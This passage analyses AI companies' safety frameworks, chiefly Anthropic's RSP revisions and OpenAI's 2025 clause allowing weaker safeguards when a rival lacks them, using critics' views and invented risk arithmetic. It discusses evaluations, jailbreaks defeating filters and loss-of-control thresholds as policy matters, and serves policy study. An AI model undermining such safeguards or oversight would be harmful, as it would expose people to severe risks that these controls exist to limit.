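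Each company agreed to set thresholds for severe risk and to continue developing or deploying a model only if it assessed that the remaining risk would stay below them. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy the model "at all, if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". The ordinary rule already forbids a company to continue while it assesses the risk as too high, even if it expects to find a safeguard later, so a halt is a less remote possibility than "in the extreme" suggests. The extreme case adds only that the company must give up on the model if no safeguard can bring the risk below the thresholds.

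The UK government highlighted that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had agreed. This mattered because the usual objection to a pause was that other countries would keep developing AI. The text contains no exception for a company whose rivals break their promises.

But each company chooses its own thresholds and assesses its own risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the companies would work with governments and others to define the thresholds before the Paris summit. Such advice might have made the thresholds more alike, but the companies kept the final decision. A company could technically keep the Seoul promise by setting its threshold so high that no model it planned to build would reach it.

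Infosecurity Magazine also reported that Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' commitment to halt. The commitment went further than the requests in his *Science* paper of the same month.

### The same promise with a looser test

On 15 October 2024, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 2.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which keeps the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The new version mainly changed how Anthropic would tell whether a model was dangerous and what it could do if the safeguards were not ready.

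| | RSP 1.0, September 2023 | RSP 2.0, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about danger | Evaluations with thresholds fixed in advance | An affirmative case that the model is far enough from danger |
| Safety buffer | Sixfold in effective compute | No fixed number, only informal forecasts |
| Time between assessments | Three months, or a fourfold rise in effective compute | Six months, or a fourfold rise in effective compute |
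| Early signs of self-copying | Trigger ASL-3 safeguards | Checkpoint that prompts more tests and preparation |
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training until containment measures are in place | Interim measures first, then stronger restrictions |

The new evidence requirement was stricter in one respect. Under version 1.0, a model stayed at its level unless it triggered a test. Version 2.0 required Anthropic to show that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold. If it couldn't, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold and strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic had to identify the likely ways someone could use the model to cause harm, test for the skills they required, and make a serious effort to bring those skills out, using versions of the model without its usual refusals. It also had to forecast how much further training would improve the results.

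Anthropic made the change because tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers or prove too cautious. Its most accurate tests also changed so often that having the board approve each one beforehand was impractical. Both are good reasons to change the tests. But an outsider, who could have asked under the first version whether the model passed half the tasks, has to judge under the second whether Anthropic's argument is convincing, usually from a summary. Within Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether it is convincing. They tell the board and the Trust before they deploy a model, but don't need their consent.

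Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer because, it wrote in the changelog, the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the right distance between current models and a threshold. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) still includes an October 2024 account of four ways the company had fallen short of version 1.0. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and it considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving smoothly. So the buffer that made version 1.0 look safe had never been fully in place. Anthropic was more honest about this in the new version, which was also less demanding.

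Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations after completing its latest round three days late. It said the three-month schedule had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. The other two shortfalls concerned the quality of the tests. Staff had replaced the placeholder tasks for autonomy without updating the policy, and some evaluations had left out basic methods for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its own compliance.

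The extra three months between tests matter mainly for improvements made after the initial training, because large increases in effective compute trigger a test anyway. Anthropic informally estimated that such improvements were worth a threefold gain per year, which is a factor of about 1.3 in three months and about 1.7 in six. That difference would hardly matter with a real sixfold buffer, but nobody knows whether it matters without one.

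The change to the self-copying threshold is harder to assess. Under the 2023 policy, a model that passed half of the sample tasks would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. Under the 2024 policy, once a model could do a wide range of software tasks that took an expert two to eight hours, Anthropic would test it further and speed up its preparations. It aimed to have ASL-3 security ready, or nearly ready, by then. According to the changelog, Anthropic had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold while it learned more, and now believed that such abilities did not call for ASL-3. The changelog does not give the evidence for this belief. The change may well have been an honest correction, but a company that decides, as its models improve, that a limit was too strict should expect people to ask for that evidence.

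Anthropic added a threshold for AI research. A model would cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, or by speeding up AI progress so much that one year brought two years' worth. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grows about 35-fold in a normal year, which is 4.2 times from more computing, multiplied by 2.8 from better algorithms and 3 from later improvements. Two years' growth in one would be 35 squared, or very roughly 1,000-fold.

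If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the two executives could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or storing the weights on an isolated network. If those failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights. Version 1.0 had not explicitly required deletion. Anthropic would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security met the standard. It expected to need these severe steps rarely because interim measures would usually be available. However, the same people who would otherwise have to stop would judge whether those measures were good enough.

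Anthropic also removed the emergency exception, replacing it with a footnote that allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival went ahead without comparable ones. This was the policy's first clause about competitors.

### The argument over responsible scaling

Anthropic's first policy set off an argument in October 2023, largely among people who agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe. The policy's defenders had ties to Anthropic or to the policy itself. Evan Hubinger worked at Anthropic. Paul Christiano and the organisation that became METR had developed the idea Anthropic based the policy on. Holden Karnofsky, who later wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments, was married to Anthropic's president.

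Hubinger called such policies "pauses done right". He argued that a pause needs a condition for ending it, because otherwise it runs out with the problem unsolved. The same criticism could be made of the pause letter. A responsible scaling policy includes such a condition, since the developer stops at a stated capability and resumes once it has the stated safeguards. He also thought that companies would more readily promise to stop later than to stop immediately, and that governments could then turn the promises into law.

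Christiano thought that even early policies like Anthropic's would reduce risk, because they made key safeguards urgent and made a pause more likely if the safeguards came late. But he did not consider them a substitute for regulation, because some companies would not adopt them, oversight would be poor, and the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. Karnofsky thought the world was not ready for what was coming and would have preferred an enforced worldwide pause. He supported the policies as a compromise with people who disagreed, as long as nobody used the policies as a reason not to regulate.

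Siméon Campos, who founded the French nonprofit SaferAI, called the policies "risk management done wrong". In established risk management, a company first decides what probability of a given harm it will accept, then derives its limits from that. Anthropic had defined its levels by capability and had not stated what probability of a catastrophe it would accept. Campos also objected to the word "responsible", which he thought would reassure governments without justification.

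Christiano's expectation about urgency has proved largely right. Anthropic predicted in 2023 that its ASL-3 requirements might start to constrain it within a year or two, and it activated ASL-3 protections twenty months later, in May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the pressure to have safeguards ready in time as a past success of the policy. This is the company's own assessment, but it did have to build the filters and security controls.

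The idea also spread, as its supporters had hoped. Within eight months of RSP 1.0, two of Anthropic's main rivals had published frameworks and sixteen companies had signed in Seoul. But METR's comparison showed that some of the policies that followed had no condition for halting development.

Hubinger's case has held up less well on the point that mattered most to him, which was that the condition for stopping had to stay in place until a model met it. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its unilateral promise, while acknowledging that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones carry on, had not yet arisen. In March 2025 it had already dropped a smaller promise, to define each safety level before training models at the level below, on the grounds that capabilities do not come neatly grouped in levels. Critics were right to worry that a company could rewrite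 its promises before they became hard to keep, but these changes don't show that the original design would have failed if Anthropic had kept it.

The approach also depends on tests that can detect when a model is dangerous, and these tests became harder to rely on as models improved. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming more difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

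Campos's description of how companies use numbers still fits most of the industry, judging by the low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave for numerical thresholds. His claim that companies would manage the danger better if they first set an acceptable probability of catastrophe remains untested. Anthropic moved the other way with its 2026 policy, which recommends "a strong argument" that a model is safe but doesn't specify what form the argument should take.

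The prediction about regulation is the hardest to judge. Christiano expected company policies to make effective regulation more likely and said he would have had serious reservations if he had thought otherwise. California has since passed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, so law followed company policies, as he and Hubinger had hoped. But the law largely leaves companies to decide when they must stop, and Campos could cite it as evidence that the companies' model limited what legislators asked for.

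## The 2025 clauses that allow weaker safeguards when a rival has none

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the beta version of its safety framework with the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it rewrote in 2026. The 2025 version added a clause that allows weaker safeguards when a rival has none. Anthropic's policy had included a shorter clause of this kind since October 2024. OpenAI's clause has more conditions, but OpenAI itself judges nearly all of them.

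### High and Critical capability

Under the framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability qualifies only if it could lead to "severe harm", which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be plausible, measurable, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Net new" means that nobody could have caused the harm in that way, on that scale or at that cost with the tools available in about 2021.

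OpenAI reduced the beta's four scores to two levels. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps a novice with only a basic technical background make a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a new threat comparable to the most dangerous known agents, or if it can make a biological weapon without human help once connected to laboratory equipment. In AI research, a model reaches High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One test for Critical is whether a model cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

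Before release, a High model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also protect it from theft during development. If the model is High in cybersecurity, then before staff use it on a large scale, OpenAI must also guard against the model itself acting harmfully. A model that reaches High only in self-improvement needs only the security controls against theft.

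At the Critical level, the requirements apply during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model. In all three areas, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". As of April 2025 it had not specified any, and it expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. Read literally, this rule ends the halt once OpenAI has written the standard, even if OpenAI has not yet met it. A broader rule partly closes this gap by requiring sufficient safeguards throughout the development of a Critical model, but OpenAI gave no figure for what is sufficient.

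The beta framework tested safeguards by re-running the capability tests on the safeguarded model. The 2025 framework calls this method "flawed" and has staff assess each safeguard separately. Zach Stein-Perlman explains in the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the old method was inadequate because a safeguarded model will usually refuse a tester who just asks a dangerous question, yet still answer a user who knows how to jailbreak it. The new method is sounder, but outsiders no longer have a single score to compare with a cut-off.

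### What sets off the competitor clause

OpenAI's clause appears in a short section on marginal risk. It applies if another frontier developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. OpenAI "could adjust" the safeguards it requires "in that capability area", so a rival's lack of safeguards against biological weapons would not justify weaker protection against cyberattacks.

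OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives a narrower trigger than the framework itself, in which a rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Under the framework, developing such a system is enough. Anyone with access can test a released model, but outsiders would find it almost impossible to assess one that exists only inside a rival's data centre.

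The clause also compares a rival's safeguards with those OpenAI has promised, which may be stronger than those it has in place. A rival with safeguards as good as OpenAI's actual ones could therefore still trigger the clause if both companies fell short of OpenAI's commitments.

The clause doesn't name anyone to decide whether its terms are met, so the framework's usual procedure applies. As in the beta version, the Safety Advisory Group advises, the chief executive or his designee decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

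### The four conditions

OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival has such a system and lacks comparable safeguards. Both are hard to confirm. OpenAI tests its own models in versions that rarely refuse, so that refusals don't hide what the models can do. It would have no such version of a rival's closed model, although a model with hardly any filters would also hide less. A missing safety report wouldn't prove that the rival lacks safeguards, because companies sometimes publish these reports months late or not at all, as Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, complained when the framework appeared.

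Independent tests could show that OpenAI had been wrong about a rival, for instance if the rival's model fell well short of High. That would be strong evidence against OpenAI's decision but would not quite prove a breach, because a company can check carefully and still make a mistake. The framework doesn't define "rigorously" or require OpenAI to publish the evidence behind its confirmation.

The duty to acknowledge the adjustment publicly is the easiest to check. OpenAI would be in breach if it lowered a requirement under the clause without issuing a notice. A leaked document, a former employee, or outside testers who noticed a missing safeguard could reveal this. But the notice could contain little detail, because OpenAI doesn't have to name the rival or state how far it has lowered its requirements.

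OpenAI must also assess that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". Because this condition depends on the company's own assessment, an outsider would need internal records to show a breach. For example, there might be records that nobody had made an assessment, or that the advisory group had found a meaningful increase and the chief executive had gone ahead anyway. A later catastrophe would not prove a breach, since OpenAI could have honestly expected the risk to stay low. The word "meaningfully" gives OpenAI further discretion. If the yearly chance of catastrophe rose from 4% to 4.5%, the company could call the rise meaningful or negligible without contradicting the text. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* omitted the word and said that OpenAI could adjust provided overall risk did not increase, which is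 a much stricter promise.

Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to validate that claim. Outside testers could try the same jailbreaks on both companies' models, and if the jailbreaks worked more often on OpenAI's, that would be good evidence of a breach. The comparison gets harder when one company has better filters and the other has better security, because the framework includes no method for weighing one against the other.

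The condition that OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the rival's sets a low minimum when the rival is very careless. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 of 100 jailbreak attempts and the rival's stop 20. OpenAI could let its own fall to 30 and still meet this condition. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI assesses that risk itself. If several rivals lacked comparable safeguards, OpenAI could also choose the weakest for the comparison, since the clause refers only to "the other AI developer".

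| Condition | Who judges it | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous confirmation | OpenAI | Records showing little or no checking; outside tests that contradict the finding would raise suspicion |
| Public acknowledgement | Anyone | A lowered requirement with no notice |
| No meaningful rise in overall risk | OpenAI | Records showing no assessment, or an unfavourable one |
| Safeguards more protective than the rival's | OpenAI, which must share information | Side-by-side tests that the rival's model passes more often |

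The clause's effect on the halt at the Critical level is less clear. The clause covers rivals with Critical systems, but it lets OpenAI adjust only "the level of safeguards" and doesn't mention halts. On a narrow reading, OpenAI would still have to stop until it had specified a standard for Critical models. But OpenAI would write that standard itself and could make it weaker because of the rival, so development might not stay stopped for long.

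### Rivals' models in the ordinary decision

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the competitor clause. When its advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments". The group reviews other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds, along with any public evidence of their safeguards.

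None of the four conditions applies here. The group might accept filters it would normally reject as too weak, on the grounds that a rival's model already offers the same help to anyone. OpenAI could then release its model without announcing that it had lowered a requirement. This is a possible use of the passage, not a stated policy, since the framework doesn't specify how much weight the baseline should carry. The changelog makes it more plausible, because it lists among the main changes a "focus on marginal risk", including the context of other systems on the market.

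Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, rivals' conduct can change the safeguards a company requires for a dangerous model, but not whether the model counts as dangerous. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release in 2025 cannot make an equally dangerous OpenAI model count as less than High. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic similarly measured help with weapons relative to the online resources of 2023.

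### Anthropic's footnote

Under a footnote in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed "a serious risk for the world". Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate.

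Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not make its clause conditional on remaining more careful than the rival or on a separate check that overall risk would stay about the same. Its scenario assumes that its own contribution to that risk would be small, but a sceptic would want that assumption checked.

Anthropic's version is stricter about who decides. Its footnote is attached to the rule on changing the policy, so Anthropic's chief executive would need the board's agreement beforehand. OpenAI's chief executive could lower a requirement first, and the board could reverse the decision afterward. Anthropic's version also includes a duty to lobby for regulation, which has no equivalent at OpenAI and resembles the narrow exception METR proposed in 2023.

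The changelog for version 2.0 doesn't mention the footnote, though it describes many smaller changes. Anthropic kept the footnote word for word in version 2.2, in May 2025. That version still required the company to pause training if a model needed ASL-3 security that was not ready, so lowering the required safeguards could have ended such a pause. Version 3.0 replaced both the footnote and the pause requirement in February 2026.

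### Google DeepMind and the others

The forum post *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) found that the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had a similar basic structure. They differ in how they refer to competitors.

Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists two versions from 2025, dated 4 February and 22 September, and a replacement dated 17 April 2026. In the 2026 version, the company says that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry applies them, and that adopting them would reduce risk for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

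DeepMind's remark gives a reason for a competitor clause but doesn't amount to one. It includes no trigger, no description of what DeepMind would do differently, and no duty to announce a change. DeepMind could cite it later to explain why it had not adopted a burdensome safeguard, and nobody could accuse the company of breaking a condition. DeepMind may also have less need for a formal exception. According to the newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the framework sets out "recommended" security levels for each dangerous capability, and a company can depart from a recommendation more easily than from a requirement.

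Meta's Frontier AI Framework includes a test of whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome. Rivals' releases can affect the result of such a test before anyone discusses safeguards. If a new model is compared with every model now available, one company's careless release could mean that no later model uniquely enables the same harm. If it is compared with what was available on a fixed date, as under OpenAI's "net new" criterion, a careless release after that date does not affect the result. OpenAI said it drew partly on Meta's framework for its five criteria.

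In December 2025, METR compared the policies of twelve developers, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. These four had also signed the Seoul commitments, as had OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the Seoul text is the most useful common standard for these companies.

| Policy and status | Trigger | What stops | Who decides | Exception for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High level, April 2025; predates the 2026 rewrite | High capability without sufficient safeguards | Release; in cybersecurity, also large-scale internal use | Chief executive or designee; the board can reverse | Yes, with four conditions |
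| OpenAI, Critical level, April 2025; predates the 2026 rewrite | Critical capability before OpenAI has specified a standard for it | Further development | Chief executive or designee; the board can reverse | The clause covers rivals' Critical systems but doesn't mention the halt |
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 and 2.2, October 2024 and May 2025; **replaced February 2026** | A model needs ASL-3 safeguards that are not ready, and interim measures fall short | Use of the model; training of models at least as capable if security is missing | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board approves a lower requirement | Yes, in a footnote |
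| Google DeepMind, version 1.0, May 2024; replaced in February 2025, and its September 2025 successor **replaced April 2026** | Early-warning tests before safeguards are ready | Deployment or development, unless the company adopts other protocols | The company | The April 2026 version remarks that some safeguards depend on adoption by others |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024; signed by all seven companies | Safeguards cannot keep risk below the company's thresholds | Development and deployment | Each company | None |

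A competitor clause is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise. If a company's risk threshold limits absolute risk, a company whose model is at the limit can't weaken its safeguards, however careless its rivals are. If the threshold limits marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists, a rival's carelessness might bring the model back under it. The Seoul text lets each company define its thresholds, so adopting a competitor clause was not a clear breach, but it weakened the promise for anyone who had understood it to limit absolute risk.

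### How people received OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's brief justification is that a rival that releases a dangerous model without safeguards could "significantly increase the baseline risk" and limit how much OpenAI can reduce risk with its own safeguards. This is an argument about marginal risk, so its strength depends on how far one company's model can substitute for another's. OpenAI said its commitment to stay more protective than the rival was meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

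*OpenAI updated its safety framework*, a Fortune article by Goldman and Kahn (2025), quotes Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the company was signalling that nothing it promised about safety was "carved in stone", and that competitive pressure governed its decisions. In the comments Fortune published, neither man addressed the four conditions.

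Marcus is right that the clause makes OpenAI's requirements less fixed, but it doesn't show that competition governs the company's decisions. A company that intended to drop its safeguards quietly would have little reason to promise a public notice. Still, the timing gave critics some grounds for suspicion. The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, said that automation had helped it strike "a good balance".

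The Fortune article overstates OpenAI's change. It said OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework also requires that the rival lack comparable safeguards and that OpenAI satisfy all four conditions. The article contrasted OpenAI's new willingness to release "high risk" models with its earlier refusal to release anything above "medium". But the beta applied that limit after OpenAI had added safeguards, so it also allowed the release of a highly capable model if safeguards lowered its score enough.

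Many of the critics in the article were more concerned about other changes, above all the removal of persuasion from the tracked risks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad overall that the framework had been updated, but he objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Bogen worried that companies were lowering the priority of risks just as their systems came closer to posing them.

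Stein-Perlman viewed the competitor clause far more favourably than Tegmark or Marcus did, although he distrusts OpenAI at least as much. He called the section on marginal risk "good". He doubted that OpenAI would keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's, but thought a promise to do so publicly and share the evidence was better than no promise. He also suggested that the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate.

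Because stopping is expensive, a company bound by a rule without exceptions is tempted to call weak safeguards sufficient. A legitimate exception lets it admit the shortfall and explain why it is continuing, but this helps only if the company uses the clause openly. At OpenAI, the advisory group also considers baseline risk, which gives the company a quieter way to reach the same decision and weakens its incentive to be candid.

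Stein-Perlman was more worried about the rest of the framework, which he thought was too weak to constrain OpenAI whether or not it used the exception. He argued that "sufficiently minimize" could describe the right standard for any capability, so readers learned almost nothing from it. He could not tell whether the High threshold for biology meant that a model could help 0.01% of novices or all of them. He also noted that OpenAI had replaced the beta's promise of independent audits with a promise of outside evaluation only when the company thinks it is warranted. He considered the new promise weaker but more honest, because he thought OpenAI had ignored the old one.

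### An analysis of what the framework permits

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines the framework more systematically. It uses affordance theory, which studies the actions that an object makes possible or difficult for different people. A speed bump, for example, discourages fast driving, while a locked gate prevents it. The paper classifies the framework's effects under six verbs: request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse and allow. Only "demand" and "refuse" describe effects that people cannot work around.

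They began with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 categories, and checked which of these the framework covers. They then classified the framework's passages by how each affects three decision-makers: the chief executive or his designee, the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

The framework requests some evaluation in three of the 24 categories, requests some research in another three, and only allows evaluation in the other 18. The researchers found no "demand" for any evaluation, because the chief executive controls the resources, appoints the advisory group and can decide without it. The one "refuse" they found works against caution, because the advisory group cannot block a decision by the chief executive. They concluded that the chief executive may deploy even very dangerous models, "especially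 if" other developers do so.

The framework's own text supports the finding about authority well. The finding about coverage needs more care because OpenAI designed the framework for severe harms and deals with many other problems elsewhere, as Coggins and colleagues acknowledge. A low count therefore doesn't mean that the company ignores the other categories.

They also found that the framework "encourages" deploying models with medium capability for severe harm, because OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" labels. This overstates the change, and "allows" would be fairer. The beta had already allowed OpenAI to deploy medium models, and the company explained that it dropped the labels because they had played no part in its operations.

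The researchers describe the competitor clause less precisely than their method would lead readers to expect. They classify it as encouraging OpenAI to tolerate more danger, although "could adjust" only gives permission, with conditions. Their quotation also omits the words about a rival that lacks comparable safeguards, so a reader relying on it might think that any rival's release of a dangerous model was enough to trigger the clause. They do reproduce the conditions, and their doubts about leaving one executive to apply them are reasonable.

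The title's broad claim that the framework guarantees nothing relies partly on the observation that it is "nothing more than a PDF file". This is true of every voluntary policy a company publishes, even a much stricter one with numerical limits and a veto for outsiders, so it doesn't help anyone compare OpenAI with its rivals. The finding that the chief executive can overrule his advisers is more informative, because another company could write a different rule.

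Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one framework, considered only three decision-makers inside OpenAI, and did not systematically examine how laws, politics or other outside conditions affect the framework's use. They also give weak evidence for their claim that the chief executive co-leads the board committee that oversees him. They cite OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee's creation, which cannot show who sat on it in September 2025.

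### Whether anyone has used these clauses

Anthropic's policy changelog shows no sign that it used its footnote. Lowering the required safeguards would have meant changing the policy, and in July 2026 the changelog covered every version since 2023. Anthropic did not cite a rival's missing safeguards as the reason for a lower requirement in any entry from the period when the footnote was in force.

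Anthropic did lower a requirement in that period, but for a different reason. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3 protections, it decided that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Previously it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company said the danger from weapons came from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That may be correct, but the change shows that a company able to revise its own policy can relax a safeguard without a competitor clause.

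It is less certain whether OpenAI has used its clause. Coggins and colleagues, writing five months after the clause took effect, mention no use of it. The rules required OpenAI to publicly acknowledge any later use, but it had no duty to announce if it instead accepted weaker safeguards because rivals' models had raised the baseline.

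## Whether a rival's carelessness justifies relaxing safeguards

Competitor clauses depend on an argument about marginal risk that a company can make in good faith. It has four premises:

1. What matters to the public is the total risk from all developers' models.
2. A careless rival already imposes a large risk.
3. One developer's restraint removes little of the total.
4. Restraint costs that developer its influence over how safely the industry develops AI.

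OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued that a careful developer may relax its safeguards when a rival has none, because staying strict would mean giving up a lot to protect hardly anyone. OpenAI argued this briefly for its 2025 clause, and Anthropic did so at greater length when it rewrote its policy in 2026.

The premise about total risk is hard to reject outright, since a victim of an engineered pandemic has no reason to care whose model helped the attacker. But it doesn't settle what a company may do. People rarely excuse a factory for polluting a river because another factory upstream pollutes it more. Even someone who cares only about total risk can conclude that a rival's carelessness calls for stricter safeguards. If society can tolerate only so much risk and a careless rival already accounts for most of that amount, the careful developer can acceptably add less than before.

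The premise about the rival needs evidence in each case, and it treats the rival's risk as fixed. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as one that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But a rival's risks may be avoidable, since regulators might stop it, its customers might leave, or it might tighten its safeguards if others promised to do the same.

### How much one firm's restraint removes

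The numbers in this example are invented. A careless rival has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a careful firm has a 1% chance. If the two dangers are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − 0.90 × 0.99, or 10.9%. If the careful firm relaxes its safeguards and its risk rises to 4%, the total becomes 1 − 0.90 × 0.96, or 13.6%.

| Invented case, with independent dangers | Total risk if each careful firm is at 1% | Total risk if each goes to 4% |
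|---|---|---|
| One careful firm and a rival at 10% | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Ten careful firms, no careless rival | 9.6% | 33.5% |
| Ten careful firms and a rival at 10% | 18.6% | 40.2% |

Without the rival, relaxing safeguards would add 3 percentage points to the total risk of catastrophe. With the rival, it adds 2.7 points, because there is a 10% chance that the rival causes a catastrophe anyway. The rival's carelessness therefore makes relaxing only a tenth less harmful. The increase would be negligible only if the rival were almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Even if the rival had a 90% chance of causing one, relaxing would add 0.3 points.

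The premise about restraint sounds plausible because the total would fall only from 10.9% to 10% if the careful firm shut down. But the firm's share is small because of the safeguards it is thinking of relaxing.

The calculation changes when one firm's model can substitute for another's. If the whole 10% comes from people who need just one unguarded model to build a biological weapon, and a careful firm with an equally capable model also drops its filters, the total risk might rise only to 10.1%. Even if ten firms did this, it would stay close to 10%.

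The argument is strong here if the rival's model is a substitute for the firm's. It has to be about as capable, since a better model might let someone succeed where the rival's would fail. It also has to be available to the same people and stay available. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, but a rival that runs its model on its own servers can repair the filters later. A firm that had relaxed its safeguards because of that model would then be the remaining source of danger.

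Once ten firms offer equally capable unguarded models, users can substitute one for another, so each model adds almost nothing to the total risk, which is still 10%. Each firm can truthfully say that restoring its own filters would barely reduce that risk. Before the others followed the careless rival, a regulator could have removed the danger by dealing with one company.

Loss of control inside a company is closer to an independent risk, although companies that train models in similar ways could suffer the same failure. That link would somewhat reduce the risk a company adds by relaxing its safeguards, but the company would need evidence of the link before relying on it.

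The argument is also weak when the model at risk is stronger than its rivals. A thief who can choose wants the best weights available, not weaker ones that are easier to steal, so the leading developer's security matters even if every rival's is bad. The argument works better for a company well behind the leader, as long as the leader's weights are easier to steal than its own.

### What restraint costs in influence

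The premise about influence holds only if a developer that slows down soon loses its influence. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, assume in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that the first company to build a system gains at least a moderate advantage, but they warn that this may be wrong. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research, knows more about what customers want and faces less uncertainty about regulation.

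How long a leader can stop before a follower catches up depends partly on how the follower makes progress. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that advances through its own research and by copying the leader's ideas. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it slows down as it gets closer. If *u* is the ratio of copied progress to the follower's own progress at the moment the leader stops, catching up takes (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u* times as long as the original lead. For a follower that gets four-fifths of its progress from copying, *u* is 4 and catching up takes about twice as long as the original lead, so a follower six months behind needs about a year.

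Gan took the size of the lead and the catch-up time from a scenario and inferred the amount of copying from them, so these figures don't measure any real rivalry. The more useful general point is that a leader can pause for longer than its lead suggests if its rivals depend on its ideas, but not if they do most of their own research.

The same model offers some evidence that restraint by one side can greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's simulation, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses for twelve months, and 27% if both do. The leader's pause gives almost the whole benefit because the leader continues safety research in the meantime. But Gan assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, for example through a defensive intervention. Without that assumption, even a 24-month pause by both countries leaves the risk at 79%.

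Some kinds of restraint can also backfire. In simulations where the follower races, a monthly limit on the leader's risk lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one. The limit slows the leader mostly near the end, when the follower can catch up by building very capable systems. This supports the worry behind competitor clauses, although it is as much a reason to slow down earlier as a reason not to slow down.

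Even if restraint would reduce a company's influence, relaxing safeguards still leaves the company having to use the influence it keeps to offset the added risk. In the invented example, the careful firm added 2.7 points of risk by relaxing, so it would have to persuade the rival to cut its own risk from 10% to about 7.2%. It might do this through lobbying or through research that the rival adopts. But a company that has just relaxed its own safeguards has a weaker case for asking others to be careful.

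### When several firms use the same exception

Under one of OpenAI's four conditions, a developer that relaxes its safeguards must keep them more protective than the careless rival's. If the rival is very careless, this is a low minimum, and if several firms adopt the rule, all of them can lower their safeguards to just above the rival's level. They may stay well above that level to protect their reputations, but the rule doesn't require it.

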